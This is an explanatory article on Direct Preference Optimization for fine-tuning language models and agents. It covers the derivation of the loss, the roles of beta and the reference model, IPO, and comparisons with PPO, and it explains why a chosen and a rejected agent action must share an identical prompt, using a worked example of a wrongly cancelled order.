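# Direct Preference Optimization and the preference pair: how a rejected and a chosen agent action with a shared prompt become fine-tuning data

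## What DPO is, and what an agent's action is

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training record holds a prompt and two responses to it, one that somebody preferred (the chosen response) and one that somebody liked less (the rejected response). Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, introduced the method in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It spread quickly because it replaced an extra model and a reinforcement-learning loop with one fairly ordinary training run.

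Developers use DPO on agents as well as chatbots. Each training record needs a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Many developers treat a user's thumbs-down on an agent's action as a ready-made record, although it provides only the prompt and the rejected response. It is less obvious where the preferred response should come from.

### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model computes probabilities for the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A response comes out of many such steps, so it has a probability too: the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write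 this as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $y_t$ its token at position $t$. The letter π stands for "policy", a word from reinforcement learning. Here it means the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Multiplying many probabilities can give a number too small to work with, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are about −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, and their sum, −1.02, is the logarithm of 0.36. This sum is called the response's log-probability, and it is closer to zero for more probable responses. An extra token can lower the sum but never raise it, so a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, regardless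 of quality.

The prompt is everything the model received before it responded: the system message (the operator's standing instructions), the list of tools it may use, the conversation so far (including the user's question), and the results of any earlier tool calls.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of each response. The process is steady and takes little compute. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes as typical a run in which the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps.

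SFT requires someone to supply a good response, and its data has no place for a bad one. Raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of all the others, since probabilities sum to one, but nothing in the record identifies a particular mistake. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coding assistant. It should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but when it writes code, it should lean towards the rarer, high-quality code in its training data.

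### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what DPO removed

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Before DPO, the usual way to use this was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages.

It begins with SFT, which gives the model a reasonable grasp of the task. In the second stage the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and human labellers pick the one they prefer. From these choices developers train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. A standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

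$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted percentages fit the labellers' choices as well as possible. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding five points to both doesn't change the prediction.

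The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the weights towards responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

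The second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and beta (β) sets how strongly that distance is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from the reference model can get high scores that are unreliable. Without the penalty, the policy may also narrow to a few high-scoring answers.

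All this takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues note that PPO needs a critic, another network that estimates how much reward to expect. Training therefore has to keep four networks running: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The policy also has to generate whole responses during training, which is slow.

DPO removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop, including the sampling of new responses inside it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the penalised objective has an exact solution for the best policy under any given reward, and that this solution can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. The loss that used to train the reward model then becomes a loss on the policy's own log-probabilities, measured against the reference model. DPO keeps RLHF's goal and still trains on preference pairs. It normally keeps the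 SFT stage too, because the SFT model serves as both the starting point and the reference.

DPO needs only a fixed file of pairs and two copies of one model. Training updates one copy and leaves the other, the reference model, unchanged. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training starts. They then don't need to keep the reference model loaded during training, which halves peak memory.

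The 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO beat PPO-based RLHF at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Lambert cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement-learning methods did slightly better, and suggests a main reason is that DPO's training responses come from other models or from earlier versions of the model being trained. DPO stayed popular anyway because it is simple to run and quick to iterate on, and in Lambert's judgement the data often matters far more than the algorithm.

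### Where DPO stands in 2026

Many open models now use DPO as a stage, often a short one, between SFT and reinforcement learning. Since 2023, much of that reinforcement learning has shifted to verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, without a reward model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the well-documented pipelines of two open models, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which both go from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

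*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the second model, also tests whether the DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning is useful. Continuing SFT on the chosen responses from the preference data lowered scores on every evaluation task, while DPO on the same data, with the rejected responses included, produced gains. In a further test on a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning gave better results overall when they started from the DPO model than from the SFT model. This is decent evidence that the contrast in a pair can teach a model something when further imitation no longer helps, at least for this model and this data.

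The DPO stage of training can be very small. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, describes a DPO run of 140 updates with 128 pairs each, or just under 18,000 pairs in total. The run came after training on 5.5 million solutions from a stronger model and before three rounds of reinforcement learning.

Other developers run DPO last. For the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral ran SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO to improve the models' conversation. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) also apply DPO after reinforcement learning in *Apertus 1.5*, an October report on a public Swiss model family. The average score on their development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one, and tool use improved by more than 12 points in both.

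Both teams used online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses during training and a judge sorts them into chosen and rejected. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the same variant. Online DPO restores the sampling and the second model for judging that the original method removed, but it still avoids PPO and its critic. Mistral's developers found it clearly better than offline DPO, which trains on a fixed file of pairs. On the larger Apertus model, however, online DPO alone led to "short and brittle" answers, and Xu and colleagues had to run offline DPO first.

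Many pipelines use other methods instead of DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists eight stages, from SFT through several kinds of reinforcement learning to a final round of RLHF, but not DPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes straight from SFT to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check every prompt in the training set. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines SFT and verifiable rewards with distillation, in which the model learns from several specialised teacher models. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the teacher model for human preferences learned them mainly through RLHF.

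Verma's rule of thumb is to skip preference tuning where a program can verify the result and keep it where quality is a matter of taste. This fits Mellum 2 well but Rufus-Air less well, because Rufus-Air's developers wanted a preference stage and chose the older method for it. Cost and habit probably play a part in such choices.

### Agents, actions and a cancelled order

An agent works through a task in steps, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits for the user. At each step, the model outputs one action, usually a tool call or a message to the user. A tool call is short text in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary software reads the text, runs the function and appends the result to the model's next input.

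In reinforcement learning terms, an agent's state is all the input the model has at one step, including everything it has done and seen so far. The action is what the model outputs in that state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. DPO treats the state as the prompt and the action as the response. A tool call consists of tokens, so it has a log-probability like any other response, and DPO can raise or lower it in the same way.

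Developers already train agents this way. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports a small round of DPO to reduce what NVIDIA calls tool hallucination, where the model tries to call a tool although the system message declares none. The developers built about 50,000 preference samples, labelling responses by whether the answer was correct and how the model had used tools. In one test, the rate of such calls fell from an already low 1.25% to zero. PayPal's developers, in *NEMO-4-PAYPAL* (2025), trained a shopping agent on 5,594 records, each with a better and a worse output for the same prompt. Verma trains a web agent with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and notes that preferences can come from guardrails (automatic checks on what an agent may do) or from outcomes in production instead of human taste.

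For example, a customer-service agent might have three tools. `get_order` looks up an order, `update_address` changes its delivery address, and `cancel_order` cancels it. A customer asks the agent to send order 1182 to 14 Elm Street instead.

In the first state, the model has the system message, the descriptions of the three tools and the customer's request. Its action, `get_order(1182)`, is sensible. The software returns the order's details, which show that the order has not shipped, so there is still time to change the address. The second state consists of the first state, this action and its result. In the second state, the model emits `cancel_order(1182)`, which cancels the order even though the customer only wanted to change the delivery address.

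A reviewer reading the run presses thumbs-down on the cancellation. The agent should have called `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")` in that state. The log contains the second state, the `cancel_order` call and the reviewer's mark, but not the `update_address` call, because the agent never made it.

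## How DPO turns a preference pair into a training signal

Suppose somebody completes the record of the cancelled order by writing the `update_address` call that the agent should have made. Papers on DPO write such a record as a triple, $(x, y_w, y_l)$: the prompt, the chosen response ($w$ for "winner") and the rejected response ($l$ for "loser"). The training program computes a single number from the triple, called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it.

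### What a pair records

SFT uses demonstrations, each of which is a prompt with one good response. A score is a number given to one response, such as four stars out of five. A ranking puts several responses to the same prompt in order, and a preference pair is a ranking of two responses.

A pair records only which response the reviewer preferred, not how good either response is or how much better the chosen one is. A reviewer could prefer one of two bad actions, such as cancelling the order over deleting the customer's account. DPO also treats a pair whose rejected response wrongly cancels an order the same as one whose rejected response is a slightly clumsy apology. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that DPO treats every pair alike, although developers can often collect richer labels than "better" and "worse".

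Scores and rankings are easy to convert into pairs. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt, scored them and formed all six possible pairs. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent, has an evaluator model score several complete runs of each task. It then pairs the two best runs with the two worst, which gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. Converting pairs back into scores is harder, since a single pair isn't enough to recover them.

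### From a preference to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the odds that a labeller prefers one response to another are $e$ raised to the difference between their rewards. This is a strong assumption because it forces the odds to multiply. If labellers prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Real preferences can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that.

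In RLHF, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means making the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. DPO keeps this loss and replaces the reward model inside it.

For that it needs a link between rewards and policies, which comes from the objective of RLHF. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is 2 if the policy makes a response twice as probable as the reference model does. The penalty in the objective is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \rho(y)$ over responses that the policy itself produces. For a single prompt, the goal is therefore

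$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho(y) \,\big]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of $\log \rho(y) - r(x,y)/\beta$. Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum $Z(x)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, minimising this quantity means minimising the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

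The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by a factor of 1.1 when β is 1.

This step also assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability and that the policy can represent any distribution. A real network can't represent every distribution because it has a limited number of weights, which it shares across all prompts. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites recent work showing that limits on the available policies can keep DPO's rewards from matching the reward that produced the preferences.

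Researchers knew the formula for $\pi^*$ before DPO, but it was hard to use because of $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ responses of just 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\rho^*$ is the ratio $\rho$ for the policy $\pi^*$. Given a policy, the formula yields the reward under which that policy would be the best one. The awkward sum is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. (With two different prompts it would not.)

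What remains is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown best policy, where θ stands for the model's weights. With $\rho_\theta$ for the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l) \big)\Big]$$

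Each of the two terms in the inner brackets is an implicit reward, equal to beta times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began. The margin is the difference between the two rewards. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, and computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from each copy of the model.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. DPO can therefore drop $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, and still represent every reward it needs to, up to a constant for each prompt.

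The mathematics is sound, but it describes the optimum reached with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that there is no theoretical guarantee that lowering the DPO loss raises the expected reward. The loss can therefore fall steadily during training while the model's responses get no better.

### What the gradient does

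The gradient shows how each training step changes the model. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, Rafailov and colleagues obtain

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight equal to the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. It is close to 1 when the rejected response's implicit reward is far above the chosen one's and close to 0 when it is far below, so pairs the model has already fitted have little effect on the update.

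An appendix to the original DPO paper subtracts the terms inside the weight in the wrong order. Taken literally, that version would give the most weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The formula in the paper's main text is right, and Lambert's line-by-line derivation agrees with it.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, called unlikelihood, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. It could make the model produce meaningless text, probably because a log-probability has no lower limit and, without the weight, nothing weakens the push to lower it.

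### The cancelled order, in numbers

Here is the running example with invented log-probabilities and β set to 0.1:

| | Before training | After some updates |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of `update_address` (chosen) | −12 | −11 |
| Log-probability of `cancel_order` (rejected) | −8 | −13 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.437 |
| Weight in the gradient | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| Odds, `update_address` to `cancel_order` | 1 to 55 | 7.4 to 1 |

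When the reference model is a copy of the starting policy, both implicit rewards are zero before training. The margin is therefore zero too, and the loss for every pair starts at −log 0.5, or about 0.693, regardless of how good or bad the policy is.

After the updates, the chosen action's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−11 + 12) = 0.1, and the rejected action's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−13 + 8) = −0.5. The margin of 0.6 corresponds to a 65% chance that the chosen action is preferred over the rejected one, and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.354.

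The odds between the two actions changed by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400, while the loss fell by little more than a third. The agent began with `cancel_order` about 55 times as probable as `update_address`, since $e^{-8}/e^{-12} = e^4$, and ended with `update_address` 7.4 times as probable as `cancel_order`.

The margin measures change since the start of training, so a positive margin doesn't mean that the model now favours the chosen action. In this example, the odds become even only when the margin reaches 0.4, at a loss of 0.513. At a margin of 0.1, the agent would still be about 20 times as likely to cancel the order as to change the address. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, defines "accuracy" as the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The accuracy in a developer's training logs would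 therefore count this pair as correct as soon as the margin rose above zero, even though the agent would still be far more likely to cancel the order.

The combined probability of the two actions also fell. `cancel_order` dropped from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 440,000, while `update_address` rose only from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 60,000. Most of the probability removed from `cancel_order` went to responses outside the pair, and the loss for this pair doesn't constrain which ones.

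### The reference model and beta

Hugging Face's software uses the starting model as the reference model unless the developer supplies another. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that produced the responses in the pairs. When that model wasn't available, they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as both the reference and the starting model, so that the data would be closer to what the model would generate itself.

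Without a reference model, the loss would compare raw log-probabilities. A short response would tend to beat a long one, and a pair that the model already ranked correctly by a wide margin would contribute almost nothing. Measuring change from the reference model gives every pair the same starting loss. The drawback is that a pair like the cancelled order, which starts at 1 to 55, gets no extra weight for starting so far behind. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* cites a 2024 finding that DPO and similar methods often improve ranking accuracy only modestly, and suggests that the reference model's influence may partly explain this.

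Hugging Face's documentation describes beta in one place as the strength of the preference signal and in another as a parameter whose higher values keep the model closer to the reference model. Both descriptions are correct, though they can seem to conflict. Beta multiplies the gradient, so a larger value makes each pair change the model more at first. It also multiplies the margin, so the loss flattens after a smaller change in the model. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the updates in the table would give a margin of 3 and a weight of 0.047, and training on that pair would be nearly over.

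Suppose that 80% of labellers prefer the chosen response, which is odds of 4 to 1. The DPO loss is then lowest when training has multiplied the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $4^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 16 when β is 0.5 and about a million when β is 0.1. Training runs usually stop long before they reach this minimum, so the learning rate and the number of updates also affect how much the odds change.

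Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, without much tuning. Hugging Face's default is also 0.1. Lambert finds beta easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, but adds that the best value depends on the model and the data.

### The objection to Bradley–Terry, and IPO

If all the labellers prefer the chosen response, the odds are infinite and so is the factor. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) bases its objection to DPO on this case. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of beta, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect.

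Such cases are normal in preference datasets. Most pairs have a single label, so the recorded preference is 100% even if only 80% of people would agree with it. The reviewer labeled the cancelled-order pair once, and at the exact minimum of the DPO loss, that label would reduce the probability of `cancel_order` in that state to zero. The reviewer is right here, but an accidental label would have the same effect.

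RLHF makes the same assumption about preferences, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same best policy even when the assumption is false, provided the best-fitting rewards are finite. They think the problem is smaller for RLHF in practice because its reward model never fits the data perfectly. Its rewards stay finite, so the penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Developers can reduce the problem by stopping training early, but then the stopping point, rather than beta, determines how far the model moves.

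Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes the goal. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the logarithm of the odds of winning a comparison, and on that scale an improvement from 50% to 73% is worth as much as one from 98.2% to 99.3%. IPO maximises the plain probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss for one pair is

$$\left( \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

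where τ plays the part of beta and $\rho_\theta$ is again the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without end. The IPO loss reaches zero at a fixed target and rises again beyond it. In the running example, τ = 0.1 sets the target at 5. The updates in the table produced a difference of 6, so IPO would pull the model back a little. At the target, `update_address` would be 2.7 times as probable as `cancel_order`.

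A finite target can also be too low. With τ = 0.2, the target would be 2.5, and the agent would still be 4.5 times as likely to cancel the order when the loss reached zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states more generally that IPO ranks all pairs correctly only if its target is large enough to overcome the reference model's bias in every one of them. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a single target pushes too hard on nearly tied pairs and limits training on pairs with a large difference in quality. This seems a real drawback for an agent that makes both trivial and serious mistakes.

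Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a handful of actions and no language model. In one, they compared each pair of three actions once, and the results formed a consistent order. DPO ended up always choosing the winner at every penalty strength they tried, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. This result demonstrates the mathematical point but doesn't show that IPO trains better language models.

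*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) gives IPO modest support at best. It compared DPO with many of its variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. IPO averaged 52.4% over five runs and DPO 49.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of variants tested. Most developers still seem to use the original DPO loss, and Hugging Face's software offers IPO as an option.

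### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues used three tasks and models that are tiny by current standards, so their results are mainly of historical interest now.

In the sentiment task, the model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method got at a given distance from the reference model. They trained GPT-2-large on pairs from 25,000 openings and made 22 training runs with different settings across the methods. DPO got more reward than PPO at every distance. It also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly instead of learning a reward model.

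The summarisation task used Reddit posts and a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that others had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Human labellers in an earlier study supplied the preferences. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57% when the models always picked their most probable token. When sampling was more random, PPO's results could fall to the level of the base GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. Further SFT on the chosen summaries brought no significant gain, so here too the rejected summaries were useful.

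In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness, but only 47% when they just asked for the better summary. Changing one instruction reversed GPT-4's preference, so the gap between 61% and 57% looks less reliable. The two models also summarised news articles, which neither had seen in this training. On these, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did 26% of the time.

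For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations that each end in a pair of responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses in the test set. It did about as well as "best of 128", a strong method that takes a lot of compute because it generates 128 responses to every prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The researchers also tried a publicly available PPO model, but they couldn't get it to beat the base Pythia model and used best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO instead.

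These experiments were too narrow to show that DPO is better than PPO in general. PPO is very sensitive to its settings, and a poorly tuned PPO baseline makes any method compared with it look better.

### Later comparisons with PPO and online training

Researchers who put more work into PPO got different results. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found PPO ahead on both dialogue and code generation. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran perhaps the most useful comparison, because they held nearly everything else constant. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both methods on the same five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

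PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Scores for factual knowledge and instruction following hardly differed. The PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may account for some of the gain in reasoning.

The choice of data made a much larger difference. Across 14 preference datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The worst dataset, a set of votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site, lowered the model's score by about five points, largely because its safety score collapsed. Ivison and colleagues also found that the quality of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the responses. This is probably the study's most relevant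 result for training an agent on reviewers' marks. A developer with limited time would do better to check the pairs than to replace DPO with PPO.

PPO's advantage probably comes partly from using fresh responses, since a fixed file of pairs goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose that after some training the agent no longer cancels orders by mistake but often enters the wrong house number. The old pair still lowers the probability of `cancel_order`, and no pair in the file corrects the new mistake.

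Online DPO avoids this by generating new pairs throughout training. In the version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model generates several responses to each prompt at every step, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the pair. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online training did better than offline training, which matches Mistral's experience. But it argues that offline methods still deserve research, especially those that go beyond the original DPO loss.

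Another known weakness of offline training is over-optimisation. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes how the quality of a model's text can stall, or even drop below that of the initial model, while the DPO loss keeps improving. Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether a slight decline late in their dialogue run was an early sign of this. One remedy is to add to the loss an SFT term on the chosen response. Developers still need to test the model's output during training, because the loss alone won't reveal the problem.

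However, offline DPO has a practical advantage for agents. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that the loss can be computed for responses from any source, including another model. The rejected action can come from last month's log and the chosen one from a person who corrects it today. Online DPO would have to return the current agent to the state where it cancelled order 1182, sample several new actions and have a judge compare them. That requires either a copy of the order system for the agent to act in or a judge who can assess a tool call without running it.

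## Why the chosen and rejected responses must share a prompt

In the derivation of the DPO loss, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because it appears in both rewards, but only if both responses share the same prompt $x$. Developers can easily break this condition when they build pairs from an agent's logs, because the good and bad actions usually come from different moments and often from different conversations.

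Two responses share a prompt if the tokens in front of them are identical, from the start of the system message to the last token before the response begins. Having the same meaning isn't enough, because a language model computes its probabilities from tokens. Two prompts that differ by one token give two probability distributions, each with its own $Z$. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) applies this rule to agents by having both actions in a pair follow the same state.

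The responses can come from any source, because the training program computes their log-probabilities from the text in the record. But the chosen response must be the better answer to the prompt in that record. A developer can therefore repair many mismatched pairs by putting both responses under one prompt and checking that the preference still holds.

### The term that no longer cancels

Suppose the chosen response answers prompt $x_1$ and the rejected response answers prompt $x_2$. The Bradley–Terry model still needs the difference between the two rewards, which is now

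$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_2)} + \beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$$

The DPO loss contains only the first two terms, so using it on such a pair omits the other two, and the training logs don't show this.

A toy case shows how large the error can be. In prompt A, a customer makes a simple request, and the agent's two actions have rewards of 2 and 0. In prompt B, the customer's parcel is already lost, so even the better action has a reward of 0, and the worse one has a reward of −2. The reference model gives each action a probability of 0.5, and β is 1.

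| | Reward | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, better action | 2 | 0.881 | 0.566 |
| Prompt A, worse action | 0 | 0.119 | −1.434 |
| Prompt B, better action | 0 | 0.881 | 0.566 |
| Prompt B, worse action | −2 | 0.119 | −1.434 |

A's worse action and B's better one both have a reward of 0, so each should win half the time. But the implicit reward of A's action is 2 lower than that of B's, so the DPO expression gives A's action a probability of only σ(−2) ≈ 0.119 of winning. The missing term accounts for the whole error, since $Z$ is 4.19 for prompt A and 0.57 for prompt B, and their logarithms differ by 2.

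Each reward under B is exactly 2 lower than its counterpart under A, so the two prompts have the same implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one can serve as an implicit reward, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1 for every prompt. DPO therefore sets the level of the rewards separately for each prompt. The agent can still choose between two actions in one state, because only the gap between their rewards matters, but the information needed to compare an action under A with an action under B is lost.

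Accurate labels can then make a good policy worse. Suppose labellers compare A's worse action with B's better one many times and correctly split evenly. With the full expression, both kinds of label have a weight of 0.5 in the gradient under the best policy, so their effects balance. Without the leftover term, labels favouring A's worse action have a weight of 0.881 and the others have 0.119. The next update raises the probability of A's worse action and lowers that of B's better one, although the policy was already optimal.

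*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same leftover term for models that read images and notes that it does not depend on the policy being trained. Omitting this term therefore changes how much each pair counts, but not the direction in which a single pair pushes the model.

### Evidence from models that read images

Researchers who train vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, sometimes mismatch prompts on purpose by keeping the response fixed and changing the picture. For example, "the car is red" would be the chosen response under a photo of a red car and the rejected response under a photo of a blue one. This is meant to stop the model from ignoring the picture and guessing from the text alone.

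In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) couldn't estimate the leftover term directly, so they tried to measure the mismatch's effect by comparing ordinary DPO with a variant that swaps pictures. The variant scored 1.97 points lower than ordinary DPO when an image generator made the second picture from scratch, and 0.56 points lower when the second picture was a careful edit of the first. The edited pictures were much closer to the originals, so the smaller drop fits the idea that similar prompts leave a smaller term. But the comparison doesn't isolate the mismatch's effect, because the variant also trains the model to contrast pictures, while ordinary DPO trains it to contrast responses.

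The remedy is to put both images into one prompt and add an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The description of the first image is then the chosen response, the description of the second is the rejected one, and $Z$ cancels again. This method beat the best competing method by 0.26 to 1.24 points across two models and two datasets, though it also includes other changes.

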